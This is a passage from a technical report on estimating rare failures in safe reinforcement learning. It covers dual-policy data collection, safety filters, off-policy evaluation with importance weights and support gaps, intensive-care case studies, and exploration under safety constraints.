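The theorem also requires that under both policies, each step has at least a 50% chance of moving closer to a violation. Under this condition, in states far enough from a violation, the variance of N is at least as large under the safer policy as under the other. Together, the two theorems imply that a safer policy has a higher upper bound on its estimation error.

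Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk towards a forbidden point. If the point is ten steps away, a walker who steps towards it nine times in ten takes 12.5 steps on average to reach it, with a standard deviation of 2.7. One who steps towards it six times in ten takes 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 35. Their formula for the variance mistakenly uses the square of the distance instead of the distance itself, which is what adding up independent stages gives. This makes their variance ten times too large here, but the variance is higher for the safer walker with either formula.

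### Does the error rise, or only the bound?

The theorems apply to a narrow set of policies. Theorem 1 requires N to have a finite mean, which implies that a violation is certain to happen eventually from any state where it can happen. Suppose a car has one chance in a million of crashing on its way to a garage, where it parks for good. N is almost always infinite for this car, so Theorem 1 does not cover it. The 50% condition in Theorem 2 also excludes policies that steer away from hazards, which are the ones we would normally call safe. The proof also has a gap. It builds the safer policy by changing one state at a time and assumes the variance in all other states stays the same, although trajectories from those states can pass through the changed one.

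A rising upper bound also does not prove that the error rises. The second term of the bound does not depend on K, the number of trajectories the agent runs. But the estimator is an average of independent samples with the right mean, so its error must shrink towards zero as K grows. The second term appears because the proof measures how far the estimate and the true F each lie from a third quantity, γ^μ, and adds the two gaps. As K grows, the estimate and the true value lie on the same side of γ^μ at nearly the same distance, so the gaps should largely cancel.

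The claim does hold in a simple case where the error can be worked out exactly. Suppose that each step violates the constraint with probability p, independently of all the others. Then F = pγ/(1 − (1−p)γ), and the relative standard error of the estimate is

√[ ( (1−(1−p)γ)² / (p(1−(1−p)γ²)) − 1 ) / K ]

With γ = 0.99 and K = 100 trajectories, this gives:

| Chance of violation per step | True F | Relative error | Absolute error | Bound on relative error from Theorem 1 |
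|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.50 | 6% | 0.029 | 280% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.090 | 22% | 0.020 | 2.3 million times F |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0098 | 71% | 0.0069 | 4 × 10⁴⁷ times F |

The relative error rises about twelvefold as the policy becomes a hundred times safer, so the paradox occurs here, though the bound is no use for estimating its size. When p is far below 1−γ, the relative error is close to 1/√(np), the formula for plain counting from the start of the report, with n = K(1+γ)/(1−γ). The 100 trajectories are equivalent to about 20,000 single trials, however long they run, because discounting gives little weight to late violations.

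The absolute error falls, as it did for plain counting, and for this agent it may matter more than the relative error. Yang and colleagues' program treats a state as feasible if its estimated F is at most 0.1. An estimate of 0.0098 with an error of 0.0069 will almost never exceed that threshold by chance. The threshold is also fairly lenient, because with the γ of 0.97 used in their experiments, a state passes even if every later step has a 1 in 290 chance of a violation.

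So sampling noise alone would probably not make a safe agent dangerous in this simple case. A more plausible cause is the one Lipton and colleagues described, where a network trained on few violations gives wrong estimates for the states that lead to them. The loop should also be partly self-limiting, since an agent that becomes less safe will collect more violations and can learn from them. The likely result is long safe stretches with occasional relapses. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the agent without their remedy had spikes in violations even late in training.

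### A second policy that looks for violations

The remedy, feasible dual policy iteration, trains two policies side by side. The main policy learns to earn reward and stay safe. The second policy, which Yang and colleagues call the dual policy, learns to violate the constraint as soon as it can. When the estimated share of feasible states in the data rises above 95%, the dual policy starts collecting half of the data. This gives the agent more examples of violations without increasing the total number of samples.

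The second policy's data over-represent violations, so the program gives each sample an importance weight. This weight is the sample's probability under the main policy divided by its probability under the second. The program approximates it by taking the same ratio for each action in the trajectory that led to the sample and multiplying these ratios together. A product of many small ratios can shrink to almost zero. To prevent this, the program limits the policies' Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to an action.

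The main experiments used a loose limit of 5 per step. Two policies that differed by the full limit would produce a typical weight of about 2 × 10⁻²² after ten steps. The samples would then contribute almost nothing, so the method probably relies on the policies staying much closer than the limit requires.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots with safety constraints. In eight tasks, a robot moves around obstacles or boundaries, and in the other six, a walking, hopping or swimming robot has to stay below a speed limit. They trained nine algorithms for 2 million steps per task, with five random seeds. Averaged over the tasks, the new method had the fewest violating steps per episode, and its reward nearly tied for the highest.

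Comparing it with the same algorithm without the second policy isolates the effect of the extra violations. In most tasks, the second policy raised the share of violating samples in the replay buffer about tenfold, from nearly always below 1%. Yang and colleagues also compared the estimates of danger with what happened, using 100,000 states in each of four navigation tasks. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the second policy and were more widely spread without it.

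The final policies were also safer on several tasks. When a simple robot had to reach a goal, violations fell from 0.61 to 0.09 steps per episode. When it had to push an object, they fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but the results varied between seeds by more than this drop. For the speed-limited HalfCheetah robot, neither version's final policy had any violations. These results are better evidence for the paradox than the theorems are, because they concern the networks and learning rule that the agent uses.

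Collecting more violations did not always help. When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold for using the second policy from 95% to 50% in tests on eight of the tasks, the main policy's average violations rose about sevenfold. Doubling the KL limit to 10 raised them twentyfold, mostly because of one task in which a car pushes an object. The extra data have to come from situations that the main policy might reach.

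Yang and colleagues intend the method for training in a simulator, where a collision damages nothing. If 5% of a buffer of 2 million samples are violations, the agent has broken the constraint 100,000 times. No operator could accept that many violations from a real car or a hospital robot, even if they made the finished policy safer. For agents that learn in the real world, Yang and colleagues suggest adding methods that permit violations only inside a model of the environment. In both cases, the agent can learn only about dangers that the simulator or model contains. If a simulated road has no ice, for example, the second policy cannot learn that the car skids on ice.

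### Agents trained behind a safety filter

Many developers instead prevent violations during training. A *safety filter*, or *shield*, checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces it if it looks dangerous. The agent can then explore without causing harm, and it often learns its task faster. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a grid world with lava, shielded agents reached high rewards early with only a few violations, while an unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept violating the constraint throughout training.

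A filter also changes what the agent learns about danger. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that, for algorithms that learn only from their current policy's data, the program has to record the action the agent proposed together with the outcome of the action the filter carried out. If the agent proposes to fly into a wall and the filter turns it aside, the record pairs the dangerous proposal with a safe result. The agent correctly learns that the proposal is harmless while the filter is on, but it learns nothing about what would happen without the filter.

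The effect shows up when researchers switch the filter off. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained agents with and without a filter on a simulated navigation task and tested them in 1,000 random environments. Some agents also received a safety reward that penalised proposals the filter would have changed.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without a filter |
|---|---|---|
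| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the agent that had trained with it did worse than one that had trained without it. The safety reward made up most of the difference, and it worked nearly as well on its own. It gives the agent a warning without a collision, but only because the designers already had a formula for how close the agent was to an obstacle. The agent therefore learns the designers' understanding of the danger, including any mistakes in it.

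Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found a similar dependence in a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. With a moderate penalty for proposed actions that the filter had to correct, the drone scored 214 out of 250 with the filter on and 31 with it off. With a penalty ten times as large, it scored 211 with or without the filter. All the policies still broke the constraints when they flew without the filter, although heavier penalties led to fewer violations.

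One reply is to keep the filter on permanently. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the best policy trained behind a perfect filter earns as much long-run reward as the best policy that is safe by itself, provided the same filter stays on after training. A perfect filter overrides an action only when it could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The agent then needs no estimate of danger. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) follows this approach with competing robots, which train behind filters with no information about them and no penalty for being overruled.

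This argument is sound, but it moves the problem of estimating danger from the agent to the filter. Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car. The first simulated the car's next moves and allowed an action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as standing still. It let through no violations in training. The second relied on a neural network's estimate of danger and let through some violations, though fewer than occurred without a filter. Many systems have no state as obviously safe as standing still is for a car, so their designers may have to rely on a learned estimate.

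A filter, or shield, that learns alongside the agent can also mislead it. *RECREG* (2026) points out that a shield may wrongly let dangerous actions through early in training, while its estimates are still poor. The agent then learns that these actions bring high rewards and may keep proposing them even after the shield has improved. *RECREG* changes the agent's learning rule to take safety into account as well.

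Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, designed a learned filter to resist forgetting. They keep old unsafe experience in a large replay buffer so that the filter's estimate of danger does not depend on what the current policy visits. On some training runs they also hand control to a backup policy meant to keep harm as low as possible. The filter's estimate assumes that the backup policy will take over after the next action, so the filter needs data on what happens when it does.

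Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this second source of data by leaving it out. In a simple task where an object speeds up and brakes along a line, the share of runs without a violation fell from 100% to 84%. In a driving task it fell from 100% to 98%. The result in the simple task varied widely between the three training seeds, which suggests that the filter failed badly with some seeds and hardly at all with others. The missing data came from a policy that was trying to be safe, so a filter can misjudge danger because it lacks evidence about escapes as well as because it lacks evidence about accidents.

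## Estimating a danger from another policy's records

A policy that avoids a danger produces few records of it, but another policy may have produced many. A hospital that wants to judge a cautious new protocol, for example, may have years of records from doctors who took more risks. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data from one policy, the *behaviour policy*, to estimate how another, the *target policy*, would perform. This doesn't require running the target policy, so the evaluation itself harms no one.

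A risky policy's records can give a precise estimate of a safe policy's failure rate. The method works far worse in reverse, because a safe policy's records contain little information about a riskier one. Evaluators need the reverse estimate when someone proposes making a safe policy less cautious.

### How reweighting works

Each record contains a situation x, the action a that the behaviour policy took there, and the outcome Y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator also needs two probabilities: b(a|x), the chance that the behaviour policy takes that action in that situation, and t(a|x), the chance that the target policy would. Their ratio is again the importance weight:

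w = t(a|x) / b(a|x)

If the target policy would take an action twice as often as the behaviour policy did, each record of that action counts double. The estimated failure rate is the average of the weighted outcomes:

estimate = (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ) / n

This estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average if the log were collected many times. In a given situation, the behaviour policy takes an action with probability b, and each appearance of that action in the log counts t/b times. The action's expected share is therefore b × t/b = t, the same as under the target policy. This fails if b is zero and t is not. So the behaviour policy must have *support* wherever the target policy acts, which means that in each such situation it must give a nonzero probability to every action the target policy might take.

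The probabilities must also be right. A program can log the probability of each action it takes, and *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) proves that the weights then remain valid even if the log omits other things that affect the outcome. Doctors do not record the probability of each decision, so an evaluator has to estimate it from what the records contain. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns that severely ill patients may get fluids earlier than others and still do worse, so an analysis that leaves out how ill they were will make the fluids look harmful.

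### A cautious log and a bold proposal

Suppose a cautious policy handled 10,000 cases and took a risky action, at random, in 0.1% of them. A proposed policy would take it in 20% of cases. The action fails 5% of the time and other actions never fail, so the proposed policy's true failure rate is 1%.

The log will contain about ten risky actions and, on average, 0.5 failures. Each risky record has a weight of 0.2/0.001 = 200, so each failure adds 200/10,000, or 2 percentage points, to the estimate.

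| Failures in the log | Probability | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 6% or more |

The estimates average 1%, but no single log can give that figure. Most likely, the proposed policy will look perfectly safe. As with plain counting, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. Observing that many would take 2 million cases under the cautious policy, compared with 10,000 under the proposed one.

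The bold policy's records can also be used to estimate the cautious policy's failure rate. A log of 10,000 cases from the bold policy contains about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. The cautious policy's true failure rate is 0.005%, and the estimate from this log has a relative error of 10%. Running the cautious policy itself for 10,000 cases would give a relative error of 141%, and matching the log's precision would take 2 million cases. Engineers create this advantage on purpose when they simulate rare events.

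An evaluator who has only the cautious log can still report an upper bound instead of an estimate of zero. If the risky action appears ten times without a failure, its failure rate is below 26% with 95% confidence, by the equation behind the rule of three. The proposed policy's rate is then below 5.2%, which is a weak bound. Applying the rule to all 10,000 records would give a bound of 0.03%, but that holds only for the cautious policy.

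### Long sequences

Many policies make a series of decisions before anyone learns the outcome. The weights of the steps multiply, as in feasible dual policy iteration, so small differences between the policies compound. According to *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this problem across the sciences, the product of the weights has a mean square of mᵀ after T steps if the weights are independent and each has a mean square of m.

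Suppose the behaviour policy takes a certain action 10% of the time and the target policy 20%. The step weights are 2 for that action and 0.89 for the alternative, so m = 0.1 × 2² + 0.9 × 0.89², or about 1.11. To judge how much data is left after weighting, statisticians use the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, this is the number of records. If one record has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1. For a large log it is about n/mᵀ:

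| Decisions per record | Effective size of 10,000 records |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 3,487 |
| 50 | 52 |
| 100 | less than 1 |

In the last row, 10,000 records are too few for the average to settle at all. If the target policy has no randomness, the usable data shrinks even faster, because a record counts only if the behaviour policy made the same choice at every step. A doctor who has a 70% chance of agreeing with a fixed rule at each decision will agree with it on all 13 decisions in only about 1% of cases.

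Importance weighting can leave a small effective sample even when sequences are short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, with two treatment decisions for each. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, so Rhee ruled out importance weighting.

For rare failures, even the effective sample size overstates the precision of the estimate, because it depends only on the weights, not on which records contain the failures. In the worked example, the effective sample size is about 250, but all the failures come from records with a weight of 200, so the estimated failure rate is only as precise as one from 50 trials of the proposed policy.

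### Actions that never appear in the log

If the cautious policy never takes the risky action, the estimate is always zero, however many records there are. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, derive the general formula. Write f(x,a) for the average outcome of action a in situation x. Then

bias = − average over x of [ sum over unseen actions of t(a|x) × f(x,a) ]

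In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percentage point, which is the entire true failure rate. The log is equally consistent with any failure rate from 0 to 20%. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a version of this result for AI systems that reason in several steps. The evaluator needs either an assumption that connects the unseen action to the recorded ones or records from a policy that sometimes takes the unseen action.

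Plain weighting gives every unseen action a score of 0. This amounts to assuming that the action never fails if Y counts failures, or that it always fails if Y counts successes. In the example, the recorded actions have a weight of 0.8, so counting failures gives a failure rate of 0%, while counting successes gives a success rate of 80%, or a failure rate of 20%. In Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments, plain weighting did much worse when they shifted the rewards from a 0 to 1 scale to a −1 to 0 scale, although the problem was otherwise the same.

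They also prove that the expected average weight is 1 minus the share of the target policy's actions that the log lacks. An average weight of 0.8 therefore indicates that about 20% of those actions are missing. Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which makes the estimate more stable. But this forces the average weight to 1, so they should check the raw average first.

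These gaps usually occur where the danger is. Sachdeva and colleagues note that designers tend to rule out actions they expect to do badly. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) gives the example of clinical guidelines that forbid a treatment for certain patients. A rule that always takes the same action in the same situation never tries an alternative, and *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail drastically on logs from such rules.

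Gaps in the log matter more over longer sequences. If a target policy takes an action that never appears in the log at 1% of steps, 63% of its 100-step runs will include at least one such action. The other 37% can still have counterparts in the log, but they contain no evidence about the missing action. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that a single gap makes the two policies' sequences mutually singular, meaning that they have nothing in common.

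### What can stand in for the missing records

The table shows how the main responses would treat the example if the log contained no risky actions.

| Response | Assumption about the risky action | Failure rate of the proposed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain or clipped weighting | It never fails | 0% |
| Restricting the target policy | None, since the policy may not take it | 0%, but for a different policy |
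| Outcome model | The model predicts its danger correctly | 20% of the model's prediction |
| Doubly robust estimate | The same | The same |
| Pessimistic estimate | It always fails | 20% |
| Bounds | None | Between 0% and 20% |
| Bounds with smoothness | It resembles recorded actions | A narrower range |

If an evaluator can change the target policy, the safest response is to restrict it, either by banning every unseen action or by capping how often the policy may take one. Sachdeva and colleagues compared these as ways to learn a policy, using image-classification and credit-card data with some actions removed. The ban did poorly, probably because it often excluded the best action, while the cap did well in all their tests. A cap also limits the harm an unseen action can add, even though the action's danger per use remains unknown. If the policy may take the action in only 0.5% of cases,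 the action can add at most 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate.

An outcome model learns from the records to predict the result of each action, then predicts the results of the actions the target policy would take. Any errors it makes on unseen actions carry over into the estimate. A model trained on 10,000 cases without a failure will probably predict a failure rate near zero for everything, including an action it has never seen. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) instead uses the data only where they cover the actions being evaluated, and uses a mechanistic model, such as one built from known biology, everywhere else. The evaluator can then see how much of the estimate depends on the mechanistic model.

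Rhee's stroke study shows how an outcome model can mislead even on recorded treatments. The first evaluation suggested that a learned treatment policy slightly outperformed the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002 in one version. But the outcome score partly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the part of the score that was predictable from their condition on arrival, the gain shrank from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Rhee treats the subtraction as a stress test because it may also remove some real benefit.

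*Doubly robust* estimators combine an outcome model with weighting. Write m(x,a) for the model's prediction. For each record, the estimator averages the predictions over the target policy's actions and adds a weighted correction for the model's error on the action in the log:

[ sum over a of t(a|x) × m(x,a) ] + w × (Y − m(x, logged action))

With full support, the estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. If the records lack some actions, they can't correct the model's predictions for those actions, so that part of the estimate depends on the model alone.

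The most detailed recent test favours the doubly robust estimator. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, compared six estimators on rules that decide who gets a limited number of offers or treatments. Plain weighting was off by more than 10% in 6.3% of test settings when the behaviour policy's probabilities were known, and in 37% to 63% when they had to be estimated. The doubly robust estimator's typical error barely changed. It also held up better than the outcome model alone when Li made that model worse on one kind of simulated data.

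These results may not carry over to rare failures. Li's weights never exceeded 50 because every action had at least a 2% chance of appearing in the log. In the worked example, where the risky action appears in 0.1% of logged cases, even a perfect outcome model would reduce the doubly robust estimator's standard error only from 1.41 to 1.38 percentage points. A perfect model would give the action's 5% failure rate, but whether a particular use fails is still a matter of chance, and the estimator multiplies each prediction error by 200.

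Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of 50 in the same example, each failure adds 0.5 percentage points instead of 2, and the typical error falls from 1.41 to 0.83 points. The average estimate also falls, from the correct 1% to 0.25%. This is an improvement by the usual statistical standard, but evaluators should be wary of reducing error by understating the danger. Clipping is easier to justify when the aim is to choose a policy. In a synthetic test in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025), every method got worse as support weakened, but one that used clipping deteriorated less than plain weighting, an outcome model or a doubly robust method.

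A pessimistic estimate is the highest risk the data allow. For an unseen action, that is certain failure. For a rarely taken one, it can be the upper end of a confidence interval, such as the 5.2% from the ten clean trials. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes work that uses such pessimism to choose policies without requiring support everywhere. This approach protects against unknown dangers, but it also rules out many harmless relaxations for lack of evidence that they are harmless.

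Bounds show how much of the answer comes from data. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, estimate a treatment's effect from the data where both options are common enough, and use the best and worst possible outcomes elsewhere. The width of their bounds is the share of people for whom one of the two options is missing or too rare. The analyst can vary the threshold for "too rare" and report the narrowest valid interval. In the worked example, keeping the ten clean records of the risky action gives a range of 0 to 5.2%, while discarding them as too few gives 0 to 20%.

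These bounds can settle a comparison when the gap is small, but strict safety limits are harder to meet. If a policy may fail at most once in 10,000 uses, the upper bound can meet that limit only if the policy enters the unseen region less often than that.

Narrower bounds require an assumption about the unseen region. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) assumes that outcomes change gradually. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% at the highest recorded speed, 50 km/h, and can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points for each extra km/h. Then it is at most 1.1% at 60 km/h. In two partly simulated tests, the paper's bounds were valid and tighter than bounds without the assumption. But many dangers jump at a threshold, such as the temperature at which a wet road freezes, and a bound based on gradual change can miss that jump.

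Other recent methods get support from other sources. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses logs from other domains, such as other hospitals, to handle new actions and rules that have no randomness. Tamano uses earlier information about the same person. Suppose a guideline forbids a drug if a patient's blood pressure is below a limit today. Among patients with the same reading yesterday, some will be above the limit today and will get the drug, so yesterday's reading provides the missing support. This removes the bias if the outcome model is wrong by the same amount for patients on both sides of the limit. Tamano reports substantial gains in experiments, but this condition may not hold if the guideline exists because the drug affects the two groups differently.

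### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues tested off-policy evaluation on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, doctors chose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and the researchers grouped these doses into 25 combinations. They used a program to learn a treatment policy from 80% of the patients, then evaluated the policy on the other 20%, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the patients.

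Of the 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step, so the other records had a weight of zero. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

The plain weighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights gave plausible numbers, but one such estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The only patients who matched that policy were those doctors had left untreated, and they were already less ill.

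The learned policy also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died. The log had no comparable patients who went untreated, so the program rated minimal treatment as possibly better than aggressive treatment, which had a bad record.

### Checks before trusting an estimate

1. Work out how often the target policy would take actions that the log lacks or barely contains, and compare this with the average weight.
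2. Count the failures in the log and the uses of each risky action. If there are no failures, report an upper bound based on those uses.
3. Calculate the effective sample size for whole sequences, and check whether the records with high weights resemble the rest.
4. Find out whether the behaviour policy's probabilities were logged or estimated. When Li's model gave every case the same probability, the settings with the highest apparent effective sample sizes had the largest errors.
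5. Evaluate policies that are obviously bad, such as never treating anyone. If they look good, the method is not working.
6. Use records that played no part in designing the target policy. In two of Li's datasets, reusing the same records overstated a policy's value by 7% and 24%.
7. Remove one record at a time and see how much the estimate changes.

*Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) introduced a fast way to do the last check. The researchers tried it on 346 intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure, whose records contained 6,863 steps of treatment. Six steps each changed the estimated value of the target policy by more than 5% when removed, and one of them changed it by 29%. At that step, a patient's blood pressure had apparently plunged, but nobody had given any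 treatment. The patient was awake and otherwise stable, and an intensive-care doctor judged that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, unimportant dip. When the researchers replaced it with the patient's previous normal reading, the step no longer had a large influence on the estimate.

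## Collecting data about a danger without causing the harm

Off-policy evaluation needs records of somebody taking the action in question. If none exist, the evaluator has to collect some or find another way to learn about the danger. Trying the action causes failures, and the number of failures people will tolerate limits how much the evaluator can learn.

Suppose a cautious policy avoids an action that fails 5% of the time, and the evaluator may cause one failure on average. That allows 20 trials. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/20), or 4.9 percentage points, which is about as large as the failure rate. There is also a 36% chance that none of the 20 trials fails, in which case the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 14%.

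The evaluator doesn't know the failure rate in advance, so 20 trials may be far too many. If the action fails half the time, they will cause ten failures on average. Stopping at the first failure limits the harm but biases the estimate upward, another case of the hot stove effect. At a true rate of 5%, dividing one failure by the number of trials gives an average estimate of 16%. An evaluator who can accept two failures can remove this bias by stopping at the second and leaving that trial out of both the failure count and the trial count. If the second failure comes on trial 31, the estimate is 1 in 30.

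### Behaviour policies built for precision

Evaluators can choose a behaviour policy that gives more precision per trial than the target policy would. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to find one. The method starts by running the target policy. After each batch of runs, it multiplies each run's score by its importance weight, squares the result, and makes the actions in that run more likely by an amount that grows with this square. Runs with extreme scores become more common, and the importance weights correct the estimate for this change.

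In a small grid world, estimates from 100 runs of the resulting policy had a mean squared error 85% lower than estimates from 100 runs of a partly trained target policy. For a fully trained target policy, the reduction was only 31%, because its scores already varied less. The method also can't help when the rare event comes from the environment rather than the policy's actions, since steering differently, for example, doesn't make ice more common.

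Hanna and colleagues put no limit on the harm caused while collecting data. In a deterministic environment, their ideal behaviour policy scales each run's probability in proportion to its score. If the score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this policy fails on every run.

A short calculation shows how little a less extreme policy would help. Let φ be the behaviour policy's failure rate and B the expected number of failures in its data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the relative error of the plain weighted estimate is at least

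√((1−φ)/B)

Running the target policy gives √((1−p)/B), which is nearly the same if both failure rates are low. For example, the bold policy from the last section uses the risky action in 20% of cases and so fails 1% of the time. Measuring its failure rate to within 10% by running it takes 9,900 trials, with 99 failures. A behaviour policy that always takes the risky action needs only 1,900 trials, but they produce 95 failures. So a well-chosen behaviour policy needs far fewer trials but causes almost as many failures, unless it fails on a large share of its runs. It can reduce harm more when the evaluator wants to measure something else, such as a robot's speed, while limiting its falls.

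Developers often design the behaviour policy in a simulator, which adds another risk if the simulator differs from the real environment. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, changed the simulated environment after training to make each method's estimates as noisy as possible. The variance rose more for two earlier methods, including that of Hanna and colleagues, than for running the target policy. Their own method, which trains the behaviour policy against the worst plausible environment, had the smallest increase, but it also has no safety constraint.

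### Limits on harm during collection

Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, estimate how much better or worse a target policy is than a safe baseline. They aim to minimize the variance of that estimate while keeping the average reward during data collection at or above (1−ε) times the baseline's, where ε is the tolerated loss.

Without earlier data, this condition must hold for any possible rewards. The behaviour policy must therefore keep at least (1−ε) of the baseline's probability for every action, and it can assign the remaining ε to actions the baseline avoids. If the baseline never takes the risky action and ε is 1%, the behaviour policy may take it in 1% of cases. Over 2,000 cases, that gives about 20 trials and, at a 5% failure rate, one expected failure. Even if the action always fails, it causes only about 20 failures.

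Wan and colleagues prove that their policy has the lowest worst-case variance of any that satisfies the constraint. In simulations with ten actions and 500 samples, it had smaller errors than two other safe methods and almost never broke the constraint. Ordinary A/B tests were slightly more precise when ε was very small, but fairly risky. Earlier data can loosen the constraint, but only for actions that appear in that data.

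A limit on lost reward can still allow a large increase in failures. If the baseline succeeds in 99.99% of cases and the limit ε is 1%, the behaviour policy's success rate may fall to 98.99%, which is a hundredfold rise in failures.

Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, extended the approach to sequences of decisions and to policies that change as data come in. They aim to estimate the target policy's average reward with the smallest mean squared error. Each episode has a separate safety value, where higher is safer. After every episode, the total expected safety value so far must be at least (1−α) times the baseline's expected total over the same episodes.

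The program keeps a safety budget, which is a cautious estimate of the total safety value so far minus the required total. If the budget is negative, the program runs the baseline. Otherwise it explores for a short initial period and then runs the policy it expects to be most informative. With α at 10%, nine episodes of the baseline make up for one episode with a safety value of zero.

### When safety rules out efficient learning

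Mukherjee and colleagues prove that in some problems no safe method can collect data efficiently, even if it is given the noise level of every action in advance. They compare each method with an ideal one that is given the noise levels and has no safety constraint. Without the constraint, good methods can shrink the gap in mean squared error between them and the ideal in proportion to 1/n^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors, but this rate may be impossible to reach with the constraint.

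In one example, three actions have safety values of 0.5, 0.5 + α and 0. The reward from the least safe action has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.001 for each of the others, so an efficient method would use most of its trials on that action, even though the safety requirement restricts it the most.

The theorem still allows a safe method to learn. Suppose the target policy uses the three actions equally often and α is 10%. The ideal method would assign 89% of its trials to the least safe action, while the best allocation within the constraint assigns about 24%. The constrained allocation has 3.3 times the variance, so it needs 3.3 times as many trials for the same precision. If α is 1%, it needs about 27 times as many. Its error still falls towards zero as trials accumulate, but the gap between the two methods shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

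Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a loose enough constraint, the gap between SaVeR and the best safe method shrinks at the 1/n^1.5 rate. The proof assumes a known, tree-shaped environment. In four simulated tests, SaVeR had smaller errors than a method that ran the target policy whenever the budget allowed. It also beat Wan and colleagues' method in the two tests with single decisions.

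*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) compares the behaviour policy with the target policy instead of a safe baseline. Its method, SCOPE, minimises the variance of the estimated reward while keeping expected cost within (1+ε) times the target policy's. The exact solution is unbiased and never has a higher variance than running the target policy, because the target policy satisfies the constraint and is therefore one of the policies SCOPE can choose.

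With ε set to 0, SCOPE matched the accuracy of the target policy's own runs on five simulated robot tasks, with 25% to 57% lower total cost. The reduction can be this large because cost and reward are separate quantities in these tests.

SCOPE's guarantee is weak when the target policy is dangerous, since the behaviour policy may then be equally dangerous. SCOPE also relies on logged data to estimate which actions matter. It can skip actions whose expected reward is zero, which is fine if the estimate is right. But if the "reward" counts failures, a model may wrongly predict zero for an action that nobody has tried, and SCOPE could then skip that action even though the evaluator needs to learn about it.

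### A low average can include a catastrophe

All three constraints limit expected reward or cost, so they can still allow a rare catastrophe. Suppose the baseline causes an average of $100 of minor damage per run and the constraint allows 10% more. An action with a one in 10 million chance of causing $100 million of damage adds $10 to the expected damage, so the constraint permits it on every run. Over a million runs, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%.

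A running total can also allow dangerous episodes to cluster. With α at 10%, SaVeR can follow 900 uneventful baseline episodes with about 100 episodes in a row that have a safety value of zero. This may be acceptable for a website testing film recommendations, but not for a hospital.

One could assign a much higher cost to a catastrophe, but the expected cost would still depend on the catastrophe's probability, which the evaluator doesn't know. Another option is to require safety at every step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies this stricter rule for a learner that does not know at the start which region is safe. Identifying that region is a separate task that needs its own data. If a catastrophe is unacceptable even once, the evaluator needs a source of information other than trying the action.

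### Asking people about actions nobody takes

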